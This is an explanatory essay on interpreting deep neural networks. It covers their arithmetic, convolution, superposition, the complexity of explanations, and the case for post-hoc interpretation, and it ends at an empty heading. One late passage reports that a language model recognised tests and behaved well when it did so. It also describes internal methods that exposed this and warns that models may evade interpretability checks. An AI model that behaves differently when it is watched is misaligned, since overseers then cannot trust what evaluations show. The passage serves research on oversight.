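# Interpreting the internal representations of deep neural networks, and whether interpretability should be a design requirement

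## What a deep network computes and what interpreting it means

A deep neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or a next word, by passing numbers through many successive layers of simple arithmetic. Engineers design the layers and the training procedure, but the rules by which the finished network tells a cat from a car lie in millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts automatically. Interpretability is the study of what such networks have learned and why they produce the outputs they do. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces this work back to the 1980s, when Geoffrey Hinton showed that small networks could learn to represent a concept across several units. The field grew quickly once deep networks began to recognise images well in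 the 2010s.

### Weights, activations and training

The basic element of a network is the *neuron*, or *unit*. It multiplies each input by a number called that input's *weight*, adds up the products (usually with a constant called the *bias*), and applies a fixed *nonlinearity* to the sum. One common nonlinearity, ReLU, leaves positive sums as they are and replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's *activation*. Neurons are arranged in *layers*, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. Without the nonlinearity, many layers could compute nothing that a single layer couldn't, because a weighted sum of weighted sums is itself a weighted sum.

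Suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons A and B, one output and no biases, and its input is (1, 2). Neuron A has weights 0.5 and 0.5, so its sum is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. Neuron B has weights 1 and −1, so its sum is 1 × 1 − 1 × 2 = −1, which ReLU changes to 0. The output weights are 2 for A and 3 for B, so the output is 2 × 1.5 + 3 × 0 = 3.

Suppose the correct answer was 2. Training uses a measure of error called the *loss*. If the loss is the squared difference between the output and the correct answer, it is 1 here. *Gradient descent* calculates how fast the loss would change if each weight rose slightly, and moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This rate is 3 for the weight from A to the output, 4 and 8 for A's own two weights, and zero for all of B's weights, since B was inactive. With a step size of 0.01, the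 three weights move from 2, 0.5 and 0.5 to 1.97, 0.46 and 0.42. The same input now produces 2.56 instead of 3, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.31. Real training repeats this over enormous numbers of examples. Nobody chose the value 0.46, and nothing in the procedure favors weights or neurons that have a meaning a person could name.

### Convolution and pooling

In a *fully connected* layer, every neuron has a weight for every input. This design makes no use of the fact that neighbouring pixels in an image are related, or that an object stays the same when it moves across the frame. A *convolution* uses both facts by applying one small set of weights, a *filter*, at every position. Lecture slides from MIT give the example of a row of ten pixels, 0 0 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0, and the filter −1 1 −1. At each position, the filter takes the pixel and subtracts its left and right neighbours. The filter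 fits at eight positions, where the results are −1, 0, −1, 0, −2, 1, −1, 0. After ReLU, the only nonzero result is the 1, at the one bright pixel with dark pixels on both sides. The filter therefore detects isolated bright pixels anywhere in the row.

Filters for colour images work the same way in two dimensions. In an example from the University of British Columbia (UBC), a filter covers 5 × 5 pixels in all three colour channels, so it has 75 weights and a bias. Sliding it over a 32 × 32 image produces a 28 × 28 map of activations. Six filters produce six maps, which the next layer takes as an image with six channels instead of three. In a convolutional layer, researchers usually use "neuron" to mean a whole channel, or one filter at all its positions, and the word has that meaning from here on. InceptionV1, a classic image classifier, has around 10,000 unique neurons, according to the online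 journal Distill.

*Pooling* shrinks the maps. Max pooling divides a map into small blocks and keeps only the largest activation in each. In the example above, max pooling over pairs turns 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 0 into 0 0 1 0. The shorter row still shows that an isolated bright pixel lies in the third pair, but no longer at which of the two positions. Course notes hosted by Stanford describe a typical image network as a stack of convolutional, pooling and fully connected layers, each of which turns one block of activations into another.

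### Residual connections and the transformer

A *residual connection* adds a layer's output to its input instead of letting the output replace the input. Many image networks have such connections, and they are central to the *transformer*, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a list of numbers, a vector, for each token position. Each of its layers contains an attention block and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) block. If h stands for the vectors that enter a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step called normalisation, the layer computes:

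h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

The attention block moves information between positions using several *heads* that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices to obtain a query, a key and a value. To update one position, the head takes the dot product of that position's query with the key of each position it is allowed to use, and divides by the square root of the key's dimension. The softmax function then converts these scores into positive weights that add up to one; for instance, scores of 2 and 0 become 0.88 and 0.12. The head uses the weights to average the values, and a fourth learned matrix converts the result into an update for the position. The MLP block processes each position separately. It is a small fully connected network that expands the vector into a much larger number of neurons, applies a nonlinearity and projects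 the result back to the original size.

Because each block only adds to a token's vector, the vector at any depth equals the token's initial encoding plus the sum of all the updates so far. This running total is called the *residual stream*. An analyst can split it into contributions from individual blocks, which is one reason Barez and colleagues consider transformers well suited to close analysis. However, later contributions depend on earlier ones, since each block computes its update from the total it receives.

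### Representations, features and polysemantic neurons

The *representation* of an input at a given layer is the pattern of activations across that layer. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network encodes, such as a picture containing fur or a sentence being in French. Sometimes a single neuron encodes a feature. A feature can also lie along a *direction*, which is a fixed weighted combination of many neurons. For example, suppose a feature lies along the direction (0.6, 0.8) in two coordinates of the residual stream, where activations can be negative. The activations (3, 4) give 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, so the feature is strongly present. The activations (4, −3) give 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × (−3) = 0, so it is absent. The individual activations are large in both cases, and someone who inspected only one coordinate would miss the difference.

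Some definitions of a feature are stricter than others. Barez and colleagues require a feature to be causally relevant as well as predictive. An analyst must be able to do more than read the property off the activations; raising or suppressing the feature must change the network's behaviour in the matching way. They also allow that a network may encode stable, reusable concepts for which people have no word. Even a perfect method would then return something hard to describe.

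A *monosemantic* neuron responds to only one feature, while a *polysemantic* neuron responds to several seemingly unrelated ones. AISafety.info's *What are polysemantic neurons?* gives the example of a neuron in an image network that activates for cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The label "cat detector" would be wrong for that neuron, and so would any explanation that relied on it. One proposed cause of polysemanticity is superposition, the hypothesis that networks store more features than they have neurons.

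### Kinds of explanation

A *local* explanation accounts for one output, such as the refusal of a particular loan application, while a *global* explanation accounts for the network's behaviour over all its inputs. The most demanding global standard that Lipton (2016) describes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* is simulatability, which requires that a person could take the input and the weights and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation behind the prediction. The two-neuron network above meets this standard, but no network in practical use comes near it. A decision tree with thousands of branches also fails it, and Lipton concludes that no family of models is interpretable at every size. A weaker standard, decomposability, requires only that each input, weight and calculation make intuitive sense by itself.

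Methods also differ in when they introduce interpretability. *Post-hoc interpretation* analyses a network that was trained without any interpretability constraint. An *inherently interpretable* model has an architecture or training procedure that makes specified explanations part of its own computation. Such models are also called ante-hoc, self-interpretable or explainable-by-design. *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) lists these terms and covers networks that produce a prediction and its explanation together, with no separate explainer. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes a spectrum that runs from models with a light constraint, such as requiring the output to rise whenever a certain input rises, to fully transparent models. Rudin says that an "explanation", as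 the word is commonly used, is a second model that imitates most of what the first one does. Post-hoc interpretation as defined here also includes direct study of a network's own weights and activations, to which objections to imitation models do not automatically apply.

Any kind of explanation can convince people without being true of the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish *plausibility*, how convincing an explanation is to people, from *faithfulness*, how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the supposed grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve,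 although the highlights reveal nothing about how the system works. Better decisions by users therefore do not prove that an explanation is faithful. Approval by human judges does not prove it either, because judges who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. The distinction matters for chatbots that describe their own reasoning. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) argues that the way language models are trained favours plausible accounts of themselves over faithful ones.

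Measuring faithfulness is harder than defining it. Jacovi and Goldberg found that existing tests rest on three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs has reasoned similarly, so the explanations should be similar too.
- Some parts of an input matter more than others and contribute independently, so deleting the supposedly important words should change the output.

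The first is doubtful as a general rule. One program can multiply 3 by 4 and another can add 4 three times, and both will return 12. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks with the same behaviour may likewise differ radically inside. Jacovi and Goldberg expect any explanation method to fail on some inputs, because every explanation simplifies, so they recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. The problem remains open six years later. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that researchers still rely on proxy tests with different assumptions, and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. Explanations from inherently interpretable models also need to be tested for faithfulness. Attention weights, for example, were once treated as a built-in explanation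 of what a language model relied on, until several studies cast doubt on their faithfulness.

### "Interpretable", "explainable" and three views of what to do

Researchers do not agree on what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Lipton observed in 2016 that "interpretability" had no formal technical meaning, and researchers have since proposed many definitions without settling on one. Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus (2026), in *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning*, collect definitions from thirteen works. In one, the two words are equivalent, while in another, explainability is the stronger notion and requires both interpretability and additional context. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds that some researchers consider interpretability a precondition for explainability, some hold the reverse, and others use the words interchangeably. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*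 (2025), an interview study, reports that most participants wanted common definitions.

Official documents do not resolve the matter. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US standards institute, keeps the words apart. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* (2025), an international technical specification, acknowledges the inconsistency and adopts "explainability" as the umbrella term. NIST's division runs almost opposite to the one that Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, propose for physicists:

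| Source | Interpretability | Explainability |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | The meaning of a system's output in light of its purpose | The mechanisms by which the system operates |
| Gambhir and colleagues | The inner workings of a model and how it reaches its output | The link between those workings and existing scientific knowledge |
| Rudin | A constraint on the form of the model itself | A second model that imitates a black box |
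| ISO/IEC | Included under explainability | Whatever enables a given audience to comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour |

An engineer who documents a network's mechanisms would thus meet a demand for explainability as NIST defines it, or for interpretability as the physicists define it. Even the narrower term "mechanistic interpretability" has several meanings. In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) distinguish four, ranging from work that establishes causes inside a network to the whole field of interpretability.

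From here on, *interpretation* means any analysis that makes a network's computation understandable to people, and an *explanation* is the account that analysis produces. The word "explainable" appears only where a source or a law uses it.

There are three competing views on how to deal with networks that nobody can read directly. The first is to train the network for performance and interpret it afterwards. The second is to make interpretability a design requirement, so that the explanation is part of what the model computes. The third is to judge a network by its tested performance, whether or not anyone can explain how it works.

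## Why convolution, pooling and depth resist a global explanation

An engineer can print every weight of a trained network and follow the arithmetic for any single image from pixels to label, but normally can't turn this into a global explanation of the network. This has several causes, some of which come from the architecture and others from what training happens to produce.

### Convolution ties each unit to everything below it

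The filters of the first layer are fairly easy to read. Each weight belongs to one pixel position and one colour, so a person can display the weights as a small picture and recognise a pattern such as a light stripe beside a dark one. Filters from the second convolution on can't be read this way, because each covers a small patch of positions but all the channels of the layer below. If that layer has 64 channels, a 3 × 3 filter has 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights. Each weight applies to a channel, and what that channel detects depends on the filter that produced it.

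A unit's weights and bias can't be interpreted without knowing what the layers beneath it compute. Suppose a unit computes ReLU(A + B − 1), where A and B are channels that output either 0 or 1. The unit is active only where both channels are active. If A marks vertical edges and B marks horizontal ones, the unit detects places where the two meet. If A marks fur and B marks dark discs, the same weights and bias produce something closer to a detector of animal eyes.

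The area of the image on which a unit depends, its *receptive field*, also grows from layer to layer. Take a network that alternates 3 × 3 convolutions with 2 × 2 max pooling. A unit in the first convolution depends on a patch 3 pixels wide. Pooling combines neighbouring units whose patches lie one pixel apart, so the width becomes 4. After pooling, neighbouring positions lie two pixels apart, and the next filter therefore reaches further across the image:

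| Layer | Distance between neighbouring inputs (pixels) | Added width | Receptive field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 1 | 2 × 1 | 3 × 3 |
| Pooling | 1 | 1 × 1 | 4 × 4 |
| Convolution | 2 | 2 × 2 | 8 × 8 |
| Pooling | 2 | 1 × 2 | 10 × 10 |
| Convolution | 4 | 2 × 4 | 18 × 18 |

A 3 × 3 patch of pure black and white pixels can take 2⁹ = 512 forms, few enough for a person to inspect them all. An 18 × 18 patch can take 2³²⁴ forms, or more than 10⁹⁷, even without colours or shades of grey. Any label for a unit in the third convolution, which responds to an 18 × 18 patch, is therefore a generalisation from a tiny sample of the patches that could activate it.

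Convolution does help the analyst by reducing the number of weights to examine. In the UBC example from the previous section, six filters on a 32 × 32 colour image have 6 × 76 = 456 weights and biases, while a fully connected layer with the same inputs and outputs would have more than 14 million weights. Each filter is also applied across the whole image, so someone who works out what it detects in one corner knows what it detects everywhere else.

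### Pooling changes the wiring from image to image

Besides discarding the position of the largest activation in each block, max pooling connects different units for different images. Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, writes the maximum as a sum in which a set of yes-or-no conditions multiplies each input, and the conditions hold for exactly one of them. For the block (3, 7, 2, 5), the sum is

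0 × 3 + 1 × 7 + 0 × 2 + 0 × 5 = 7.

If another image turns the 7 into a 1, the sum becomes

0 × 3 + 0 × 1 + 0 × 2 + 1 × 5 = 5.

For the first image, the block passes on the value of its second unit, and for the other image it passes on the value of its fourth. A 28 × 28 map contains 196 such blocks with four possible choices each, which makes 4¹⁹⁶, or about 10¹¹⁸, combinations. Many of these can never occur because neighbouring units share pixels, but there is no simple rule for identifying them.

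This also affects local explanations. In the block (3, 7, 2, 5), raising the 3 to 4 changes nothing, so a method that measures the effect of small changes will give that unit no importance. Raising it to 8 would make it the only unit that determines the output.

ReLU also acts as a switch, turning a neuron on for some images and off for others. Attention heads in transformers compute new averaging weights for every text, so the connections in a language model depend on the input even without pooling.

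### Depth multiplies linear pieces

In a network of convolutions, ReLUs and max pooling, the input image determines which ReLUs are active and which values the pooling layers pass on. Once these are set, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds. The space of possible inputs therefore divides into *linear regions*, and within each region the output is a fixed weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. The network is as easy to explain within one region as any linear model, but the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth.

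The standard example is the *tent map*, which needs only two ReLU units:

t(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − 1/2)

Between 0 and 1/2 only the first unit is active, and the output 2x rises from 0 to 1. Between 1/2 and 1 the output is 2x − 4(x − 1/2) = 2 − 2x, which falls to 0. The graph is a tent with two straight sides. Suppose a second copy of the same layer takes this output as its input. While x moves from 0 to 1/2, the first layer's output covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so the graph of the second layer's output forms a complete tent. It forms another while x moves from 1/2 to 1. The result has four straight pieces, and every further layer doubles the number, so L layers produce 2ᴸ pieces on the interval from 0 to 1.

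*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the number of parameters grows only linearly with the number of compositions, while the number of linear pieces grows exponentially. Twenty layers with a total of 40 units can produce 1,048,576 pieces. In a network with one hidden layer and a single input, each ReLU adds at most one bend to the graph, so the same function would take 1,048,575 units.

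In the three-layer network, the output is 0.8 at x = 0.1 and rises by 0.08 whenever x rises by 0.01. This local explanation is complete and faithful for x between 0 and 0.125. Extending it to x = 0.2 gives 1.6, but the network returns 0.4 because the slope there has the opposite sign. A full set of local explanations would amount to a global one, but the set for the twenty-layer network would have more than a million entries.

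Replacing the deep network with a simpler model that imitates it doesn't always avoid this. Telgarsky proved that much shallower networks must be exponentially large to approximate some deep networks well, and the proof also covers decision trees. In one case, the deep network has 62 layers and 93 nodes, and its outputs lie between 0 and 1. Any single decision tree with up to 2²⁷ nodes (about 134 million) differs from it by at least 1/64 on average.

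These constructions show what depth can do, but training may produce something very different. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* (Hanin and Rolnick, 2019) studies the typical network instead of the most complicated one. It counts *activation regions*, which are regions of input space where every input turns on the same neurons. A network has at least as many of these as linear regions, and usually about as many. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under reasonable assumptions about the weights, the average number of activation regions at the start of training has an upper limit that depends on the number of neurons and inputs but not on depth.

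Hanin and Rolnick then trained fully connected networks on images of handwritten digits and counted the regions in flat two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons, or 1,800 for three layers of 20 neurons. It dipped slightly during training and then recovered, but never grew exponentially. Even networks that had to memorise random data ended up with roughly as many regions as they started with. Hanin and Rolnick argue that a large number of regions requires neurons that switch on and off repeatedly as the input changes. This takes either very steep or very finely coordinated responses, which seem hard to learn by gradient descent.

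This is good evidence that the tent map is a poor model of ordinary networks, but their regions may still be too numerous to list. The theorem excludes networks that reuse weights, as convolution does, and a two-dimensional slice is a very small part of the input space. A digit image has 784 pixels, and in 784 dimensions even a single layer of 60 neurons with random weights produces 2⁶⁰ regions, or about 10¹⁸. *Empirical Bounds on Linear Regions of Deep Rectifier Networks* (Serra and Ramalingam, 2018) calls enumeration prohibitive and estimates the number of regions by sampling.

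### Features may outnumber neurons

An analyst who had mapped every connection would still have to work out what the units represent. Polysemantic neurons make this difficult. According to the *superposition hypothesis*, they arise because a layer represents more features than it has neurons by giving the features nearly perpendicular directions. An active feature then looks like a faint trace of several others, an effect called *interference*. The hypothesis holds that networks can tolerate interference if most features are absent from most inputs, because overlapping features then rarely occur together.

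Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether a network can learn such an arrangement. They generated artificial inputs x, each a list of n features that are zero with some fixed probability and otherwise lie between 0 and 1. The network had to compress the list into a smaller number of values, m, and then reconstruct it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the matrix W is the direction that stores one feature, and Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns exchanged. The loss is the squared difference between x and x′, weighted by each feature's importance. In one experiment, the network had two hidden values in which to store five features. When the features were active most of the time, it stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When all five were equally important and each was active only 5% of the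 time, it stored all of them, in directions pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon. A version without the final ReLU never stored more features than it had hidden values.

The simplest case to calculate has three features in two dimensions. If they are equally important and equally rare, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two of these is −0.5. Suppose that each feature is either 0 or 1 and that b is zero:

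| Active features | Hidden values h | Before ReLU | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that occurs alone is recovered perfectly, because ReLU removes the negative interference. When two features occur together, each is recovered at half strength, and three together cancel completely. The triangle therefore works better when features rarely coincide. If each feature is active 5% of the time, two or more coincide in only 0.7% of inputs, and the average squared error is about 0.004. Storing two features perfectly and always guessing the average value of the third would give an error of 0.0475, about twelve times as much. If each feature is active half the time, the triangle has an error of 0.56 and the other strategy only 0.25.

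In the triangle, the first hidden value is 1 when feature 1 is active and −0.5 when either of the others is, so someone who examined only that value would find that it depends on three unrelated features. To interpret such a layer, an analyst has to find directions that the architecture doesn't specify, without knowing how many there are. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find these directions automatically.

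The toy model proves that superposition can occur in a trained network. Elhage and colleagues write that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks", and researchers challenged the superposition hypothesis in 2026. Polysemantic neurons can also arise without superposition. For example, a network can multiply two numbers by using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some neurons responding to the sum and others to the difference. Each neuron then depends on both inputs, even though two dimensions are enough to represent the inputs separately.

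### The computational cost of exact explanations

Computational complexity theory can be used to compare kinds of model without reference to any particular network. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose that one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering precise questions about its decisions takes less computation. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output. One of their questions is which input values form a *sufficient reason*, a set that settles the output whatever the other inputs are, and small sets are the most informative.

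Suppose a bank approves a loan if 5a + 3b + c + d is at least 5, where each letter is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and an applicant answers yes to all four questions. The yes to a is a sufficient reason for the approval, since the sum can't fall below 5 while a is 1. The yeses to b, c and d are together also sufficient, but a is the smallest sufficient reason because it needs only one answer. A computer can quickly find a smallest sufficient reason for any linear model's decision. It ranks the inputs by how much they contribute to the decision and adds them in that order until the remaining inputs can't reverse it.

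The other models need some vocabulary:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.
- NP contains the problems where a "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time, and coNP those where a "no" answer has one.
- Σ₂ᵖ contains the problems that would be in NP if a computer could settle any NP question in a single step.

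A problem is *complete* for a class if it is as hard as anything in the class. Most researchers believe that P is smaller than NP and that NP is smaller than Σ₂ᵖ.

For a decision tree, a computer can easily check a proposed sufficient reason by following every branch compatible with it and testing whether they all end in the same answer. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-complete, because the number of candidate sets grows exponentially. For a neural network, even the check is coNP-complete. The obvious method tries every combination of the free inputs, and 30 free inputs have more than a billion combinations. Finding the smallest reason combines both searches and is Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

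Barceló and colleagues give formal support to the common belief that linear models and trees are easier to interpret than networks. Their evidence that depth makes networks harder to interpret is weaker, because the problems they studied are already hard for networks with only a few layers. They needed a finer theory and a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP to show that finding the smallest input change that reverses the decision is harder for a class of networks with 36 layers than for the same kind with 6.

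These questions are all local. Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) added global versions in *Local vs. Global Interpretability*. A *global sufficient reason* is a set of inputs, such as "a and b", whose values alone determine the output in every possible case.

| Problem | Linear model | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check a local sufficient reason | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest local one | P | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
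| Check a global sufficient reason | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest global one | coNP-complete | P | coNP-complete |

For linear models, the global questions are harder than the local ones. For trees and networks, however, the smallest global reason is formally easier to find than the smallest local one, because there are fewer candidates. Suppose 21 people vote on a proposal that needs 11 yeses to pass. If everyone votes yes, any 11 of the votes are a minimal sufficient reason for the result, and there are 352,716 such sets. Bassan and colleagues proved that a model has only one minimal global reason, made up of all the inputs that matter in at least one case. For the vote, it is all 21 people. A computer can find it by going through the inputs once and dropping each one that never matters. For a network, each of these checks is still coNP-complete, so finding the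 global reason is hard, though less hard than finding the smallest local one. Some global questions are also harder than their local versions in networks. Testing whether an input is necessary for one decision takes polynomial time, while testing whether it is necessary for all decisions is coNP-complete.

Answering the easier global question would not help a person much either. For an image classifier, almost any pixel can change the decision on some borderline image, so the minimal global reason would probably be a list of nearly all the pixels. The list would be correct for every input, but it would leave out how the network combines the pixels.

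All these comparisons assume that the classes differ, which nobody has proved. In October 2026, OpenAI refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time, but the weaker assumption still stands. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by the theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that the new algorithm doesn't apply to NP problems in general. In particular, it gives nothing new for Subset Sum, the problem from which Bassan and colleagues derived their hardness result for linear models. The practical effect is even smaller. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider calculated that the algorithm remains an exhaustive search for every input that would fit in a computer's memory.

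### Hard cases and particular networks

A hardness result means that no fast method works for every network in a class. There may still be a fast method for the networks people train, or a quick answer for a particular network. Barceló and colleagues list the focus on worst cases among the limitations of their work. They also don't claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human understanding. Bassan and colleagues point out that existing software for verifying networks can carry out the individual checks behind a global sufficient reason.

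A network with a huge number of regions can still have a short explanation. The twenty-layer tent network has over a million linear pieces, but every layer just folds the interval in half and stretches it back to full length. A person who knows this can predict the output for any input with twenty easy calculations. The explanation is short because the network repeats one simple operation, which a list of its regions wouldn't show. Mathematically, training can produce regularities like this but doesn't have to, so the only way to find out whether it does is to look inside trained networks.

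## The case for training first and interpreting afterwards

The first of the three views is that developers should train a network for performance and then study what training produced. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, compares training to growing a plant or a bacterial colony. Engineers set the conditions but can't predict the exact structure that emerges. He wants an "MRI for AI", a scan of a finished model with a high chance of finding problems such as a tendency to deceive people or seek power.

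### The networks already exist

The most capable networks are already in use, and their developers trained them without any interpretability constraint. Anyone who wants to understand these networks has to use post-hoc methods, so Barez and colleagues expect such methods to remain important in the medium term.

Amodei also argues from urgency. In April 2025 he thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, but that a reliable MRI for AI would probably take five to ten years. On that schedule, researchers are already late, and having to replace today's architectures first would delay them further.

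This is a strong reason to do post-hoc research, but a weaker reason to keep building networks the same way. Developers often replace their leading models, and each replacement is a chance to change the design. The remaining arguments apply even to a developer starting from nothing.

### Concepts that nobody listed

An interpretable design may require its developers to choose in advance which concepts the network should use, and they can choose only concepts they already know. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that networks often solve problems in ways people would not. For example, some image classifiers recognise a fish partly by the fingers of the angler holding it.

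Another of their examples is a small transformer that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, where 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. A person would add the numbers and subtract 12. The transformer learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which treats numbers roughly as angles. Nine o'clock is 270° and five o'clock is 150°, which add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, or two o'clock. Researchers understood the method only after taking the network apart, so probably no one would have put it on a list beforehand.

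The unexpected concepts in these cases are curiosities or flaws, but others could be discoveries. Sharkey and colleagues argue that if a network predicts protein structures better than any human method, it probably represents something about proteins that people don't yet know.

Chess provides a test of this idea. AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength by playing against itself, without seeing human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that many human chess concepts had nevertheless emerged in its network. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, then searched for concepts that humans lacked.

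They started from AlphaZero's own choices. In any position, the program explores many possible continuations, prefers one and rejects others. Schut and colleagues assumed that a concept behind this preference would appear as a direction in the network's activations, and that positions in the preferred line would score higher along this direction than positions in the rejected lines. (They also searched for the reverse, where the preferred line avoids something.) Suppose a layer had only three neurons, with these activations:

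| Move | Preferred line | Rejected line |
|---|---|---|
| First | (2, 1, 3) | (1, 1, 4) |
| Second | (4, 1, 2) | (2, 3, 1) |

The direction (1, 0, 0) qualifies because it scores 2 against 1 on the first move and 4 against 2 on the second. The direction (0, 0, 1) fails because it scores 3 against 4 on the first move. Many directions usually qualify, so the method chooses one whose weights have a small total size, which tends to set most of the weights to zero.

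Schut and colleagues then filtered the concepts for novelty and teachability. To test for novelty, they compared the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games with those on positions from grandmasters' games. AlphaZero's games produced more varied activation patterns in two late layers. The researchers searched those layers and kept only concepts containing information missing from the human games. To test whether a concept was teachable, they showed examples of it to another AI agent that didn't know it and checked that the agent improved faster at playing such positions.

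In one of the resulting examples, White's queen and rooks are lined up against a weakened black king. Most players would continue the attack by capturing a pawn or piece with a rook. AlphaZero instead withdraws the queen to regroup on the other side of the board. This is slow and relieves the pressure on the king, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

Finally, four top grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some examples, and then tried new puzzles. Their scores rose from 0 to 42%, from 33 to 58%, from 25 to 42% and from 38 to 44%, according to a preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023).

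All four grandmasters improved, but the experiment was small and compared each player only with their own earlier score, so practice or easier puzzles could explain part of the gain. Answers also counted as correct only if they agreed with AlphaZero. The new concepts often combined or applied familiar ideas in ways that break with human principles, and Schut and colleagues found them hard to name without oversimplifying. The grandmasters learned from examples instead of definitions. The study is therefore better evidence that a network can contain teachable knowledge no one had listed than that researchers can put this knowledge into words.

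A study of another chess program suggests where such knowledge may be concentrated. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) examined a transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers, although these layers drive the program's superior play. Human concepts might therefore describe the network least well near its final decision. The drop could also mean that the deeper layers still encode these concepts in a form the test couldn't detect.

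The argument from unlisted concepts applies only to designs that fix the concepts before training. Other interpretable designs restrict the form of the network, for example by forcing most of its weights to zero, and let it learn the concepts during training.

### Evidence that training hasn't touched

Amodei compares testing a model for deception by its behaviour to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. The answer may be informative, but the questioner is worried precisely that it will be dishonest. Reading the network's internals could provide a second source of evidence, as long as it doesn't fail in the same cases as behavioural tests.

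An internal check adds more to behavioural tests when its errors are independent of theirs. Suppose behavioural tests miss 10% of dangerous models and an internal check misses 20%. If the errors are independent, only 2% of dangerous models pass both. If every dangerous model that passes the behavioural tests also passes the internal check, 10% pass both, and the check has added nothing. Supporters of post-hoc interpretation therefore want to keep their tools out of training, since a network trained to score well on a tool might learn to do so without having good internals.

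Supporters of this approach often cite Anthropic's tests of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025), a statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that the measured rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and behaved well when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The intervention only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, and it also changed the model, so 8% is not a precise estimate of the rate in real use. But a simple internal method had shown that the behavioural tests alone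 were misleading.

Keeping an interpretability tool out of training doesn't guarantee its independence. Barez and colleagues warn that capable models may learn to represent information in ways that resist published methods. Amodei imagines developers scanning a model, treating the problem and scanning again, as a doctor would with a patient. Repeating this until the scan looks clean may also select a model whose problems the scan can't detect, even if no training step used the scan directly.

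### Tools that improve after the model is built

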